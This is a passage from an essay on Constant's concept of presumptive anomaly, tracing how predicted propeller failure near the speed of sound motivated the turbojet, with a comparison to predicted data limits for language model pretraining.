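# Presumptive anomaly: the turbojet and the predicted limits of deep learning

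## Piston engines, jets and language models: the background

A presumptive anomaly is a failure that engineers predict from theory for a technology that still works well. The historian Edward Constant introduced the term in 1973 to explain why engineers began work on the jet engine while piston engines and propellers still met the needs of airlines and air forces and were improving every year. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be a modern example. Researchers have predicted that developers will run out of human writing to train these models on, but the models are still improving.

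From the first powered flights until the 1940s, nearly every aeroplane used a piston engine to turn a propeller (the piston-propeller system). *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019), a study that applies Constant's idea to computer hardware, reports that engine power rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, and speed from 200 to 400 miles per hour. Those increases average about 12% a year in power and 3.5% a year in speed. The figures fit aircraft in ordinary service better than record-breakers, since a British racing seaplane had already passed 400 mph in 1931.

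Airframes and propellers were improving as well as engines. *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Kinney and colleagues, 2007), a documentary history of American aerodynamics, describes an "airplane design revolution" that began in the 1920s. Streamlined metal monoplanes replaced biplanes of wood and fabric, landing gear became retractable, and pilots could change the angle of their propeller blades in flight. Most of these changes were still to come in January 1930, when the British engineer Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet, so the first jet engineers were not responding to a stalled industry.

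### Thrust, power and Mach number

Thrust is the force that drives an aircraft forward. Propellers and jets both produce it by throwing air backwards, and the reaction pushes the aircraft the other way. As NASA explains in its teaching material on propulsion, the amount of thrust depends on how much air passes through the system and how much its speed changes. Leaving aside the small mass of the fuel and any pressure difference at the exit, the relation is

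F = m × (Vₑ − V₀)

where F is thrust, m the mass of air handled each second, V₀ the speed of the aircraft and Vₑ the speed at which the air leaves. An engineer can therefore get the same thrust by speeding up a great deal of air slightly or a little air violently. Propellers do the first and turbojets the second.

A piston engine draws air into a cylinder, mixes it with fuel and burns the mixture. The hot gas pushes a piston, and a crankshaft converts the piston's back-and-forth motion into rotation. In an aircraft, the shaft turns a propeller. Each propeller blade has the cross-section of a wing, and as it spins, it produces a force the way a wing produces lift, but directed forward. The air that passes through the engine contributes very little thrust, so the aircraft relies almost entirely on the propeller.

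A turbojet has no propeller. NASA's *Turbojet Engine* describes how air moves through it. A compressor, made of rows of spinning blades, raises the pressure of the incoming air. Fuel burns in the compressed air, about two pounds for every hundred pounds of air. The hot gas then blows through a turbine, which works like a windmill and drives the compressor through a central shaft. The turbine takes only part of the gas's energy. The rest accelerates the gas through a nozzle at the back, so that it leaves faster than the air came in, and this difference in speed produces the thrust.

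The engine and the part that moves the air are separate, so engineers can replace one and keep the other. A turboprop, for example, is a gas turbine that drives a propeller, and the C-130 military transport still uses four of them. The distinction matters for the history because theorists foresaw mainly the failure of the propeller, and only secondarily that of the piston engine.

Power is the rate at which an engine does work. For an aircraft in steady flight, the useful power is thrust multiplied by speed, and one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second. In NASA's example, the Wright brothers' aircraft produced 130 pounds of thrust at 32 mph, or about 11 horsepower. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it grows roughly with the cube. Doubling the speed of a given aircraft at a given height therefore takes about eight times the power. By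 that rule, an aircraft that needed 3,500 horsepower to fly at 400 mph would need 28,000 to fly at 800, even if the air behaved the same way at both speeds.

Not all the power that goes into the air helps the aircraft along, since some of it is left behind in the moving wake. Propulsive efficiency is the useful share. Lecture notes from MIT define it as thrust times flight speed, divided by the power given to the air, and show that the same expression holds for propellers and jets. With the thrust equation above it reduces to

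efficiency = 2 / (1 + Vₑ/V₀)

A turbojet propels an aircraft much more efficiently at high speeds than at low ones, as some made-up but plausible numbers illustrate. At 200 mph, a propeller that sends air back at 250 mph has a propulsive efficiency of 89%, while a jet with an exhaust speed of 1,200 mph has an efficiency of only 29%. At 600 mph, the same jet's efficiency rises to 67%. Anyone who judged the turbojet at the ordinary speeds of the 1920s therefore had good reason to dismiss it.

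An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. NASA's *Beginner's Guide to Compressible Aerodynamics* calls flight below Mach 1 subsonic, flight near it transonic and flight above it supersonic. Sound travels at about 770 mph at sea level on a warm day, but at only about 660 mph in the cold air at 36,000 feet, so an aircraft flying at 400 mph is at Mach 0.52 at sea level and Mach 0.61 at the higher altitude.

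Below about 250 mph, the density of the air around an aircraft stays practically constant, according to NASA. Above that speed, some of the aircraft's energy goes into compressing the air, and the forces on wings and blades start to change. These compressibility effects grow as the aircraft nears the speed of sound. In the 1920s they were a remote concern for the aircraft as a whole. At the average rate of progress from the mid-1920s to the mid-1940s, 3.5% a year, aircraft would not have reached 770 mph until the 1960s. Propeller tips meet these effects at much lower aircraft speeds, because they spin as well as move forward.

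### From theory to airliners

The transition took about a quarter of a century. In 1926 the British engineer A. A. Griffith published an aerodynamic theory of turbine design, which treated the blades as small wings. Whittle applied for his patent in 1930, and both he and the German physicist Hans von Ohain had experimental engines running in 1937. The first turbojet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew in Germany on 27 August 1939, and the first British one in May 1941. German factories began mass production of a jet engine in 1944, for the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter. The de Havilland Comet carried the first jet airline passengers in 1952, and by the 1960s all large airliners had turbine engines.

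### What Constant took from Thomas Kuhn

Constant came to this history through the study of turbines and found the usual explanations of invention inadequate, because the turbojet was neither the product of a lone genius nor merely a new combination of old parts. For a better account, Constant drew on Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had changed how scholars describe the growth of science.

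Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a body of theory, methods and model solutions that determines which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like. Most research is "normal science", which solves puzzles within that framework. Kuhn called a result that doesn't fit the paradigm an anomaly. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Instead of giving up Newton's theory, some of them looked for an unseen planet that would explain the difference, as one had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Scientists resolve most anomalies within the paradigm, but a stubborn one can lead to a crisis, and a crisis can end in a revolution, in which the community moves to a new paradigm. In Kuhn's account, scientists keep the old paradigm until they have another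 to replace it. In Mercury's case, the replacement was Einstein's general relativity, which explained the orbit in 1915.

Constant applied this vocabulary to engineering. As De Liso and colleagues summarise the view, a technological paradigm is a shared way of seeing a technology, not just a device or process, and it gives a community of practitioners a common basis for action. In normal work, practitioners refine the paradigm. For the engineers of the piston-propeller system, this meant better fuels, superchargers (pumps that force extra air into the engine at altitude) and more cylinders. The economist Giovanni Dosi later called the path of such work a "technological trajectory". A revolution occurs when the community, or a new one beside it, starts to build on different principles.

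Anomaly is the hardest of Kuhn's terms to apply to technology. Mercury's orbit contradicted an implication of Newton's theory, but a propeller has no such implications for an aircraft to contradict by failing to reach 800 mph. A machine fails only relative to a purpose, and the purpose can change. In engineering, the usual counterpart of Kuhn's anomaly is a functional failure that users already experience, such as an engine that overheats or a bridge that sways. No such failure prompted the turbojet. Its inventors had a calculation about conditions that no aircraft in service had yet met, and Constant needed a new term because the calculation seemed to play the role that a failure normally plays.

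### How a language model learns

Deep learning is a way of training neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers and adjustable numbers called weights. The largest networks have many billions of weights. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) describes how training works for text. It starts with random weights. The network predicts the next piece of a sequence, and the training procedure computes how far the prediction was from the truth and adjusts the weights to make the true sequence more likely. It then repeats these steps with more text.

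A language model is a network that has gone through this procedure. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the model's general ability comes from this one simple process, and that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence it produces.

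Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how well the process has worked. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

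log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one in four, that token contributes 1.39 to the sum. At one in two it contributes 0.69, and at certainty nothing, so lower is better. The same quantity, with the logarithm taken to base 2, is the average number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions. Hence the habit among researchers of speaking of prediction and compression as one thing. The number means little apart from the test behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores change with the data and with the way a developer cuts text into tokens, which makes comparison between companies hard.

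After pretraining, models go through a second stage of training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Pretraining loss does not measure this learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning.

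Language models, like aircraft, have more than one part that engineers can improve or replace. A shortage of human text threatens pretraining first, but it does not necessarily threaten deep learning as a whole, just as trouble with propellers did not necessarily mean trouble for engines. Pretraining is also not visibly in decline. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own test data has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

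That puts an observer of AI in roughly the position of an observer of aviation around 1930, who saw a technology improving rapidly and had a theoretical reason to think the improvement must stop. It is hard to infer from a predicted limit that a paradigm is about to change, in large part because the timing is uncertain. Engineers could use aerodynamic theory to predict the speed at which propellers would fail, but to predict when the change would come, they also had to guess how quickly aircraft would approach that speed and whether anyone would have a working alternative by then.

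## What a presumptive anomaly is

Constant introduced the idea in a 1973 article in the journal *Technology and Culture* and defined it most fully in a book, *The origins of the turbojet revolution* (1980). A presumptive anomaly occurs when "assumptions derived from science" give engineers reason to expect either that the conventional system will fail or work badly under some future conditions, or that "a radically different system will do a much better job". The conventional technology has not failed "in any absolute or objective sense", which is how Constant explains the name: "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist; hence presumptive anomaly."

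### Predicted failure and predicted superiority

The two halves of the definition need different evidence. An engineer can predict that propellers will fail at high speed from a theory of propellers alone, and the prediction could be right even if nobody ever thought of a better engine. Predicting that a different system will do much better also requires a theory of that system, good enough to support a comparison, but it doesn't require the old system to fail. The early advocates of the turbojet had some evidence of both kinds. Aerodynamic theory gave them reason to expect trouble for propellers near the speed of sound, and Griffith's 1926 work on turbine blades gave them reason to think a gas turbine could be efficient enough to power an aircraft.

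Predicted superiority is the easier condition to meet, since most inventors think their device will do a much better job, so a lot depends on the words "radically different". The economist Brian Arthur (2007) offers a usable test in *The structure of invention*. Every technology works by a base principle, the idea of using some effect for some purpose, and an invention in the full sense achieves its purpose by a principle new to that purpose. James Watt's separate condenser greatly improved Thomas Newcomen's steam engine but kept its principle, so Arthur counts it as an improvement, though one that mattered more to the economy than many inventions. A supercharger likewise keeps the principle of the piston engine. The turbojet passes the test because it gets its thrust from a constant flow of air through a gas turbine.

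Arthur also distinguishes inventors who start from a need that existing methods don't meet from inventors who start from an effect that suggests a use. This pairing only roughly resembles Constant's, because both forms of his definition require a prediction. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, the idea of using them to look inside the body followed almost at once, and nobody had needed to predict that older methods of diagnosis would fail.

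### Failures, lagging parts and trends

In a 1984 essay, the historian Rachel Laudan identified five sources of engineering problems. Some problems come from the environment, and no technology has yet solved them. Others are functional failures of technologies in use. A third kind arises when engineers try to extend a past success, for instance by building a longer bridge, and a fourth when related technologies improve at different rates. Constant's presumptive anomaly belongs to the fifth source, potential failure, which is the only one that would not exist without theory.

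Users can notice a functional failure without any theory, but in practice it can be hard to separate from a potential failure. Arthur writes that designers in the 1920s wanted to fly in the thin air at high altitudes, where aircraft could go faster, but that piston engines had trouble getting enough oxygen there, even with superchargers, and propellers had less "bite". Pilots had known since the First World War that engines lose power as they climb, so this part of the case against the piston-propeller system came from experience. According to Arthur, Whittle was looking for a light, efficient engine that could work in thin air and, if possible, do without a propeller. That specification addressed both the loss of engine power, which pilots had experienced, and a weakness of propellers that most of them had not.

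The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a component that lags behind the rest of a system and holds it back, like a stretch of a military front that has fallen behind the advance. Thomas Edison's direct-current network had one because it could not carry power far at a reasonable cost. Edison reduced the problem with a new wiring scheme, and other engineers later solved it with alternating current. Hughes told American Heritage that Edison habitually viewed a situation as a system of components, found the weak one and concentrated on it. An engineer can find a reverse salient this way because it already limits the system. The propeller was not yet holding aircraft back in 1930, but it would become a reverse salient if airframes and engines improved until it alone kept aircraft from going faster.

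Kuhn's kind of anomaly leads people to doubt part of a theory because they trust an observation, as astronomers did when they took Mercury's orbit seriously as an anomaly. The jet pioneers instead trusted the theory and doubted the propeller, although propellers still worked well at the speeds that aircraft in service had reached. Constant's analogy with Kuhn has a further weakness. Di Nucci Pearce and Pearce (1989) argue in *Technology vs. science* that markets, industries and institutions shape technology so strongly that its development is better described as continuous and incremental than as a series of Kuhn's crises and revolutions. This is a serious objection to Constant's larger model, but the definition of a presumptive anomaly can still hold, because engineers may have theoretical grounds for seeking a different principle whether the change that follows is sudden or gradual.

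A presumptive anomaly also differs from an extrapolated trend. It describes what will happen when a technology reaches certain conditions, often without a date, whereas a trend can indicate only when the technology will reach them. For example, in 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The projection held for about a decade, after which the doubling time lengthened to between 18 and 24 months.

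### Five conditions for a strong case

Constant's wording covers weak cases as well as strong ones, so a vague worry with some science behind it would qualify. The turbojet suggests five conditions that a strong case should meet. They are a reconstruction, not Constant's own list, and are meant to let people judge a prediction before they know how it turned out.

1. The prediction rests on a well-tested theory.
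2. The limit applies to the whole class of designs, including designs that nobody has tried.
3. Some users want to reach the region where the limit binds, and can pay to get there.
4. There is a rival, at least on paper, whose principles promise to work in that region.
5. Engineers have no way round the limit before it binds.

The theory behind the turbojet was well established. According to De Liso and colleagues, aerodynamics became a mathematically rigorous field in the 1920s, and the whole community accepted its results. But a theory that engineers have tested only at ordinary speeds could still be wrong at much higher ones. Evidence from other objects at those speeds helps, and artillery shells had flown faster than sound for decades before aircraft came close.

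Whether a limit covers a whole class depends on how one describes the class. Thermodynamics provides a clean example. No heat engine that takes in heat at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one can have an efficiency above

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

where both temperatures are in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. An engine that runs on steam at 200°C and gives off heat at 30°C can therefore turn at most 36% of the heat into work, and no improvement to its valves or cylinders will change that. At 600°C the ceiling is 65%. The limit is absolute for every engine working between given temperatures, but an engineer with better steel can change the temperatures. A claim about a whole class should therefore state which quantities it holds fixed and why they must stay fixed.

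The turbojet meets the condition about users because propellers lose efficiency before an aircraft reaches the speed of sound, and air forces wanted to fly at those lower speeds. De Liso and colleagues point out that theorists were worrying about the speed of sound when the fastest aircraft flew at half of it, and that today's airliners still fly below it. Few users would have had reason to care about a limit that applied only at the speed of sound.

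A predicted failure is a presumptive anomaly only if there is a rival that could avoid it. Light travels about a third slower in glass than in air, so traders who wanted faster messages between the financial markets of Chicago and New York had a reason to move from fibre-optic cable to microwave links. Anyone who worked this out while fibre still met their needs had found a presumptive anomaly. Microwave links have a limit too, since no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The theory behind that limit is at least as good, and traders want speed just as much, but it is not a presumptive anomaly because there is no faster kind of signal to switch to. The rival can be a principle that nobody has yet turned into a working machine. In Arthur's account, the principle often comes years before the technology, and most of the labour goes into solving the subproblems in between. Leo Szilard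 conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, long before anyone knew how to separate enough uranium to build a bomb.

The hardest condition to establish is that there is no way round the limit, because engineers would have to show that nobody will think of one. De Liso and colleagues mention the belief that the wavelength of light would ultimately limit how fine a pattern manufacturers could print on chips. Engineers could instead use electrons, which have a much shorter wavelength. A rival technology can also make a way round more likely by spurring engineers to improve the old one. This is called the sailing-ship effect, and it is the opposite mechanism to presumptive anomaly. Anyone who acts on a presumptive anomaly therefore always takes some risk of being wrong, however good the theory is.

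These conditions fit predicted failure better than predicted superiority. If the old system faces no limit, the question is whether ordinary improvements can close the gap before the rival is ready. Theory can help estimate the gap, but how fast engineers close it depends heavily on how many of them work on the old system and how much money they have.

### How good the grounds are

Constant's definition requires the assumptions behind a presumptive anomaly to come from science. De Liso and colleagues think this is too narrow, because technologists could tell from practical knowledge that packing more transistors into a given space would cause heat problems. They seem right, but if practical knowledge counts, many other kinds of evidence might too, and some support a prediction much better than others.

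A physical law is the best ground for a presumptive anomaly, because it also covers designs that nobody has thought of. But engineers need further assumptions to apply the law to a particular machine, and those can be wrong. De Liso and colleagues report that everyone in the semiconductor industry agreed that physics limited the technology, but that nobody had an estimate of where the limit lay. Knowing only that a limit exists does little to help someone decide whether to start on a replacement this decade or in fifty years.

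Next comes a fitted regularity, a formula that matches past data without a full explanation of why. The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a famous one in 1936. Each time the total number of aircraft built to a design doubled, the labour needed for each one fell by about 20%, or

labour for the nth aircraft = labour for the first × n^(−0.32)

By this formula, halving the labour takes almost nine times as many aircraft, and halving it again takes almost nine times as many as that. Someone could reasonably predict that progress will become too slow to be worth the cost. But the exponent describes how factories had learned up to then, and a new way of building aircraft might change it. The scaling laws of deep learning, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation, are also patterns fitted to data.

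An estimated stock of a resource is the weakest of these grounds. Suppose that a stock S remains, that consumption is now C a year, and that consumption grows continuously at a rate g. The stock will last for

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gS/C)

years. A stock of 100 times current annual use would last a century if consumption stayed level, but only about 30 years if it grew at 7% a year. If the stock turned out to be twice as large, that would add only 9 years. Rapid growth thus makes the date surprisingly insensitive to errors in the size of the stock. The weakness lies elsewhere, in deciding what belongs in the stock. How much of a resource is usable depends on prices and techniques, and users can often find a substitute. An estimate of this kind may show convincingly that consumption can't keep growing as it has, without showing that the technology will stop improving.

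This ranking is by confidence that the limit is real. The order can reverse when ranking by how easily each basis yields a date, because the stock formula gives a year as soon as someone fills in the numbers, while a physical law also requires a forecast of how fast the technology will approach the limit.

### Borderline cases

Constant offered the wider model as an ideal type, the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified picture that brings out the essential relations. Real cases will fit it imperfectly, and some that fit poorly help show where the model stops applying.

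Whether a predicted limit is a presumptive anomaly depends on what people want the technology to do. The turbojet, for example, runs into a limit at high speed. At Mach 3 in the cold air of the stratosphere, air slowed down at the inlet heats up to about 330°C before the compressor has done any work on it, which leaves less room to add heat before the turbine gets too hot. A ramjet avoids the problem because it has neither compressor nor turbine. There is therefore a sound theory and a plausible rival, but airlines have shown no interest in going that fast. Concorde, which cruised at about Mach 2, left service in 2003 and had no successor. The limit gives the designer of a fast missile a reason to change engines, but it gives airlines none. A limit can become a presumptive anomaly when people's purposes change, even if the physics stays the same.

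If only one engineer believes in the limit and has a poor theory, the first condition is not met. But believing in it alone is little evidence of poor reasoning, because, as Arthur notes, often only some practitioners are aware of a need for some time. Wider support does affect the outcome. In Constant's 1973 article, as De Liso and colleagues report it, the revolution comes when a significant minority of the relevant community moves to the new paradigm and its development becomes self-supporting. Before that point, a presumptive anomaly may explain why one person spent ten years on an engine, but not a change in the industry.

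A limit that historians find only in hindsight is not a presumptive anomaly. Someone using modern aerodynamics could work out limits on the sailing ship that no shipbuilder ever calculated. Those limits were real, but they can't have been anyone's reason for building steamships. Identifying a presumptive anomaly therefore means finding out what people thought at the time. In his 1953 memoir, which Arthur quotes, Whittle recalls that the idea of the turbojet soon seemed "very obvious", but it is natural to remember an idea that way once it has worked. A document from before the first engine ran is better evidence, though even a patent usually describes the device more fully than the reasons for it.

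### The objection from hindsight

The same problem affects the whole concept. Perhaps historians speak of a presumptive anomaly only when the successor technology has succeeded. Some engineers always have theoretical doubts about a successful technology, and most of them leave little trace. If the turbojet had failed, few people would now study the calculations behind it. On this view, the term merely credits the doubters whose alternative succeeded, and it explains very little.

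The best reply is that the definition concerns what engineers had reason to expect when they began, and that historians can also apply it to projects that failed. De Liso and colleagues did so with IBM's superconducting computer, which the company abandoned in 1983 while ordinary chips kept improving. They argue that its engineers had good reasons for their expectations, even though ordinary chips did not fail when the engineers predicted.

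The reply works, but it limits what we can conclude from a presumptive anomaly. If an anomaly can turn out to be mistaken, identifying one explains why a reasonable engineer might start work on something else, but does not show that the old technology is about to fail. One example of a losing technology also can't establish how often such engineers are right, especially as De Liso and colleagues were writing after superconducting devices had reappeared in a new kind of computer. A fair count would have to start with all the predictions and track what happened to each.

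## Why propellers fail near the speed of sound

The case against the propeller begins with geometry. A blade tip spins as well as moving forward, and because the two motions are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives its speed through the air:

tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²)

where V is the speed of the aircraft, n the number of revolutions per second and D the diameter of the propeller.

At 6,000 metres, sound travels at about 316 metres per second. The tips of a propeller 3.3 metres across, turning at 1,400 revolutions per minute, move at 242 metres per second from rotation alone. When the aircraft flies at 400 mph (179 metres per second), the tips move through the air at 301 metres per second, or Mach 0.95. At 500 mph they reach Mach 1.04, although the aircraft is only at Mach 0.71.

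Turning the propeller more slowly would reduce the tip speed, but it would also reduce the thrust. To keep the tips down to Mach 0.85 at 500 mph, this propeller would have to turn at about 870 revolutions per minute. Slower blades produce less force, and a larger share of it points sideways, so the outer part of each blade would give only about half the forward push for the same shape and angle to the air. The designer would need more blades or wider ones to make up the loss. Slowing the propeller also can't make any part of a blade move through the air more slowly than the aircraft does.

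### What shock waves do to a blade

Each slice of a propeller blade acts like a wing. It meets the air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack, and the flow produces lift at right angles to the blade's path and drag along it. The air speeds up as it passes over the curved surface, so it can exceed the speed of sound in places while the blade itself is still moving well below that speed.

A pocket of supersonic flow like this usually ends in a shock wave, a very thin region where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. The shock turns some of the flow's energy into heat, and the pressure jump can make the air behind the shock break away from the surface. Drag then rises steeply and lift falls.

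The effect on efficiency depends on the ratio of drag to lift. For one slice of a blade, leaving aside the energy lost in the wake,

efficiency = (1 − ε tan φ) / (1 + ε / tan φ)

where ε is drag divided by lift and tan φ is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed at which the slice goes round. At the tip of the example propeller at 500 mph, tan φ is 0.92. If drag is 3% of lift, the slice is 94% efficient. If shock waves push drag up to 20% of lift, efficiency drops to 67%, and at 30% it is 55%. The losses start at the tips and spread inwards as the aircraft goes faster, so a propeller doesn't stop working at Mach 1. It gets steadily worse over a range of speeds on either side.

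### Power and thrust at higher speeds

The engine has to make up for whatever the propeller wastes. The power it needs in level flight is

P = ½ρV³SC / η

where ρ is the density of the air, S the wing area, C the drag coefficient (a measure of drag that allows for size, air density and speed) and η the efficiency of the propeller. As long as C and η stay the same, going from 400 to 500 mph takes 1.95 times the power. If efficiency also falls from 0.80 to 0.60, it takes 2.6 times.

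The table applies this to an imaginary fighter that needs 1,500 horsepower to fly at 400 mph at 6,000 metres. It uses the example propeller and assumes that the drag coefficient never changes.

| Flight speed | Propeller efficiency | Tip Mach number | Drag (pounds) | Thrust from 1,500 hp (pounds) | Power needed (hp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mph | 80% | 0.87 | 630 | 1,500 | 630 |
| 400 mph | 80% | 0.95 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
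| 500 mph | 80% | 1.04 | 1,760 | 900 | 2,930 |
| 500 mph | 60% | 1.04 | 1,760 | 675 | 3,910 |

A piston engine delivers a certain power, and thrust is power divided by speed, so thrust falls as the aircraft goes faster, even if the propeller loses no efficiency. Drag also rises. A turbojet's thrust stays roughly constant over the same range of speeds. One that produced 1,760 pounds of thrust at both 400 and 500 mph would deliver 25% more useful power at 500.

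The cube law fits the history of real aircraft quite well. De Liso and colleagues report a tenfold rise in engine power, which by itself should have multiplied speed by 2.15; speed actually doubled. Some of this agreement must be luck, because aircraft also became heavier, more streamlined and able to fly higher.

The argument so far combines three claims: propellers lose efficiency, piston engines become too heavy for the power they must supply, and the airframe itself limits speed if the drag coefficient also rises near the speed of sound. When Whittle filed his patent in 1930, some of these claims had much stronger evidence than others.

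### Testing blades at high speed

*The High-Speed Frontier* (Becker, 1980) traces early suspicions about the speed of sound to Benjamin Robins, who fired projectiles into a heavy pendulum in the 1740s. He calculated the air's resistance from the pendulum's swing and found that the law of resistance changed at about the speed of sound. By 1900, physicists studying projectiles had established that this change depends on the ratio of an object's speed to the speed of sound. By the end of the First World War, propeller tips were moving fast enough for the effect to matter, although aircraft themselves were still too slow.

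The first propeller tests were British. E. J. H. Lynam ran a model with walnut blades in still air, at tip speeds up to 1,180 feet per second, slightly above the speed of sound. Thrust fell and blade drag rose, but the test gave no detailed measurements. Another early British test used a full-size propeller with very thick blades. The stream of air behind the propeller disappeared when the tips reached the speed of sound, so the propeller can have produced hardly any thrust at that speed.

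In the United States, Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales of the Army's engineering division held a piece of blade still and blew air past it. No existing wind tunnel was fast enough, so they built one at McCook Field in Ohio, with a throat 14 inches across and a 200-horsepower motor. Their results appeared in 1920 as Report 83 of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the research agency that later became NASA. According to Becker, the tunnel reached about 675 feet per second, or Mach 0.64, but Caldwell and Fales miscalculated the speed because they used the density of the air in the room instead of that of the thinner air in the tunnel.

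Even at that speed, thick sections and sections at high angles of attack lost a lot of lift in the McCook Field tunnel. Caldwell and Fales called the point where this began the "critical speed" and the disturbed flow a "burble". In 1920 they did not connect the effect with the speed of sound. In their report, the aerodynamicist George de Bothezat wrongly attributed it to a limit on how much shearing the air could stand before it left the surface.

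The Bureau of Standards ran the most thorough of the early American tests. *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Airfoils at High Speeds* (Briggs, Hull and Dryden, 1925) describes how the researchers borrowed a 5,000-horsepower compressor at a General Electric factory and aimed a jet of air about a foot wide at six steel blade sections. Each section was 3 inches from front to back, with a thickness of 10% to 20% of that length. A balance measured the forces on them at air speeds from 550 to 1,000 feet per second, roughly half to 95% of the speed of sound.

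For the thickest section at small angles, lift behaved normally up to about 65% of the speed of sound and then dropped quickly. Thinner sections kept their lift to higher speeds, and the lift of the 10% section at low angles changed little over the whole range. Drag generally rose with speed, and for thick sections at moderate angles it began to rise much faster at about the speed where lift began to fall.

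Briggs and colleagues also supposed that losses begin when the air reaches the speed of sound anywhere on the blade's surface, an explanation that has lasted. Air speeds up most over thick sections and at large angles of attack, so blade sections with those features should fail first, and they did.

The experimenters did much of their work while General Electric was running factory tests on the compressors, so they could not control the air speed and often could not repeat a reading. They estimated the error in the forces at about 2%, but warned that applying the results to a blade in open air would introduce larger errors of unknown size. They also pointed out that only the very tip of a propeller moves at the tip speed and that the tip is usually thin. They therefore concluded only that propellers "of customary design" would suffer a serious loss of efficiency as their tips approached the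 speed of sound.

British tests on complete model propellers supported this. G. P. Douglas and R. McKinnon Wood tested 2-foot wooden propellers, driven by a turbine, in a low-speed wind tunnel. Becker reports that losses began at about 78% of the speed of sound for a blade whose tip section was 10% thick. At a tip speed of Mach 1.08, efficiency had dropped from 0.67 to 0.36. *The effect of high tip speeds on the performance of aeroplane propellers* (1924), an Edinburgh thesis, reports considerable losses starting at 75% of the speed of sound, based on a model whose tips reached 1.2 times that speed.

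*Full-scale tests of metal propellers at high tip speeds* (Wood, 1931, NACA Report 375) then reported results for full-size propellers. Full-scale tests mattered because air can flow differently round a small model than round a large blade. NACA's John Stack used measurements on small blade sections from the agency's 11-inch high-speed tunnel to calculate how a full-size propeller in such a test should have performed. According to Becker, the calculation matched the test reasonably well, except that the real propeller began to lose performance at a somewhat higher Mach number than Stack had expected from the small sections. The difference was too small to cast doubt on the loss itself.

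### What the tests did not settle

Sylvanus Reed, however, got contrary results with metal propellers at about the time of the McCook Field work. The blades, formed from billets of an aluminium alloy, tapered towards the tips, and the outer sections of some were only about 4% thick, far thinner than those of wooden blades. In still air, at tip speeds up to nearly one and a half times that of sound, Reed found no significant change near the speed of sound and only a small loss beyond it. He remarked on a "tradition general among aeronautical engineers" that there was a physical limit at the speed of sound, and found that this belief rested on Lynam's tests alone, which had used thick blades with blunt edges.

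Reed was right that much of the trouble came from the shape of the blades. But in still air, only the outer part of a blade moves fast. On an aircraft flying at 500 mph at 6,000 metres, every part of the blade moves at Mach 0.71 or more, including the thick part near the hub that has to carry the load. Neither thin tips nor the British tests, which used a low-speed wind tunnel, could show what would happen there.

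By 1930, engineers had good evidence that ordinary propellers lost efficiency when their tips approached the speed of sound. They also had a good idea of why, and several ways to postpone the loss. They could use thin metal blades, or gear the propeller to turn more slowly than the engine. Propellers with adjustable pitch would help further. In Becker's judgement, these measures entirely removed the problem for the aircraft speeds foreseeable in 1925, and most of the researchers moved on to other work.

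This makes the early history a little awkward for Constant's account. The community had accepted the science, but most of its members concluded that they should improve propellers. To see a reason for a new engine, people also had to expect much higher flight speeds, and few did. Becker found only rare suggestions of very high speeds in writing from the mid-1920s, among them a prediction in a 1924 French document that aircraft would reach Mach 0.8 or more by 1930 with some new but unspecified means of propulsion.

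The prediction became much more definite once aircraft had passed 400 mph. In *Propeller-Design Problems of High-Speed Airplanes*, a paper for NACA, Dickinson used wind-tunnel data to calculate the highest efficiency a propeller could reach at higher speeds. Beyond 500 mph at 20,000 feet, efficiencies much above 40% did not appear possible. Dickinson treated this as a reason to speed up research on jet propulsion.

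Dickinson acknowledged that the calculation assumed blades could not become radically thinner, and cautioned that its conclusion was not infallible because no propeller had yet been reliably tested at a flight speed above 400 mph. The caution was justified, since Maynard and Steinberg later measured efficiencies of up to 84% at a tip Mach number of 1.1 with thin blades (*The Effect of Blade-Section Thickness Ratios*). Dickinson's figure described the propellers of the time, with some allowance for better blade shapes, rather than a limit on all propellers.

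### The weight of piston engines

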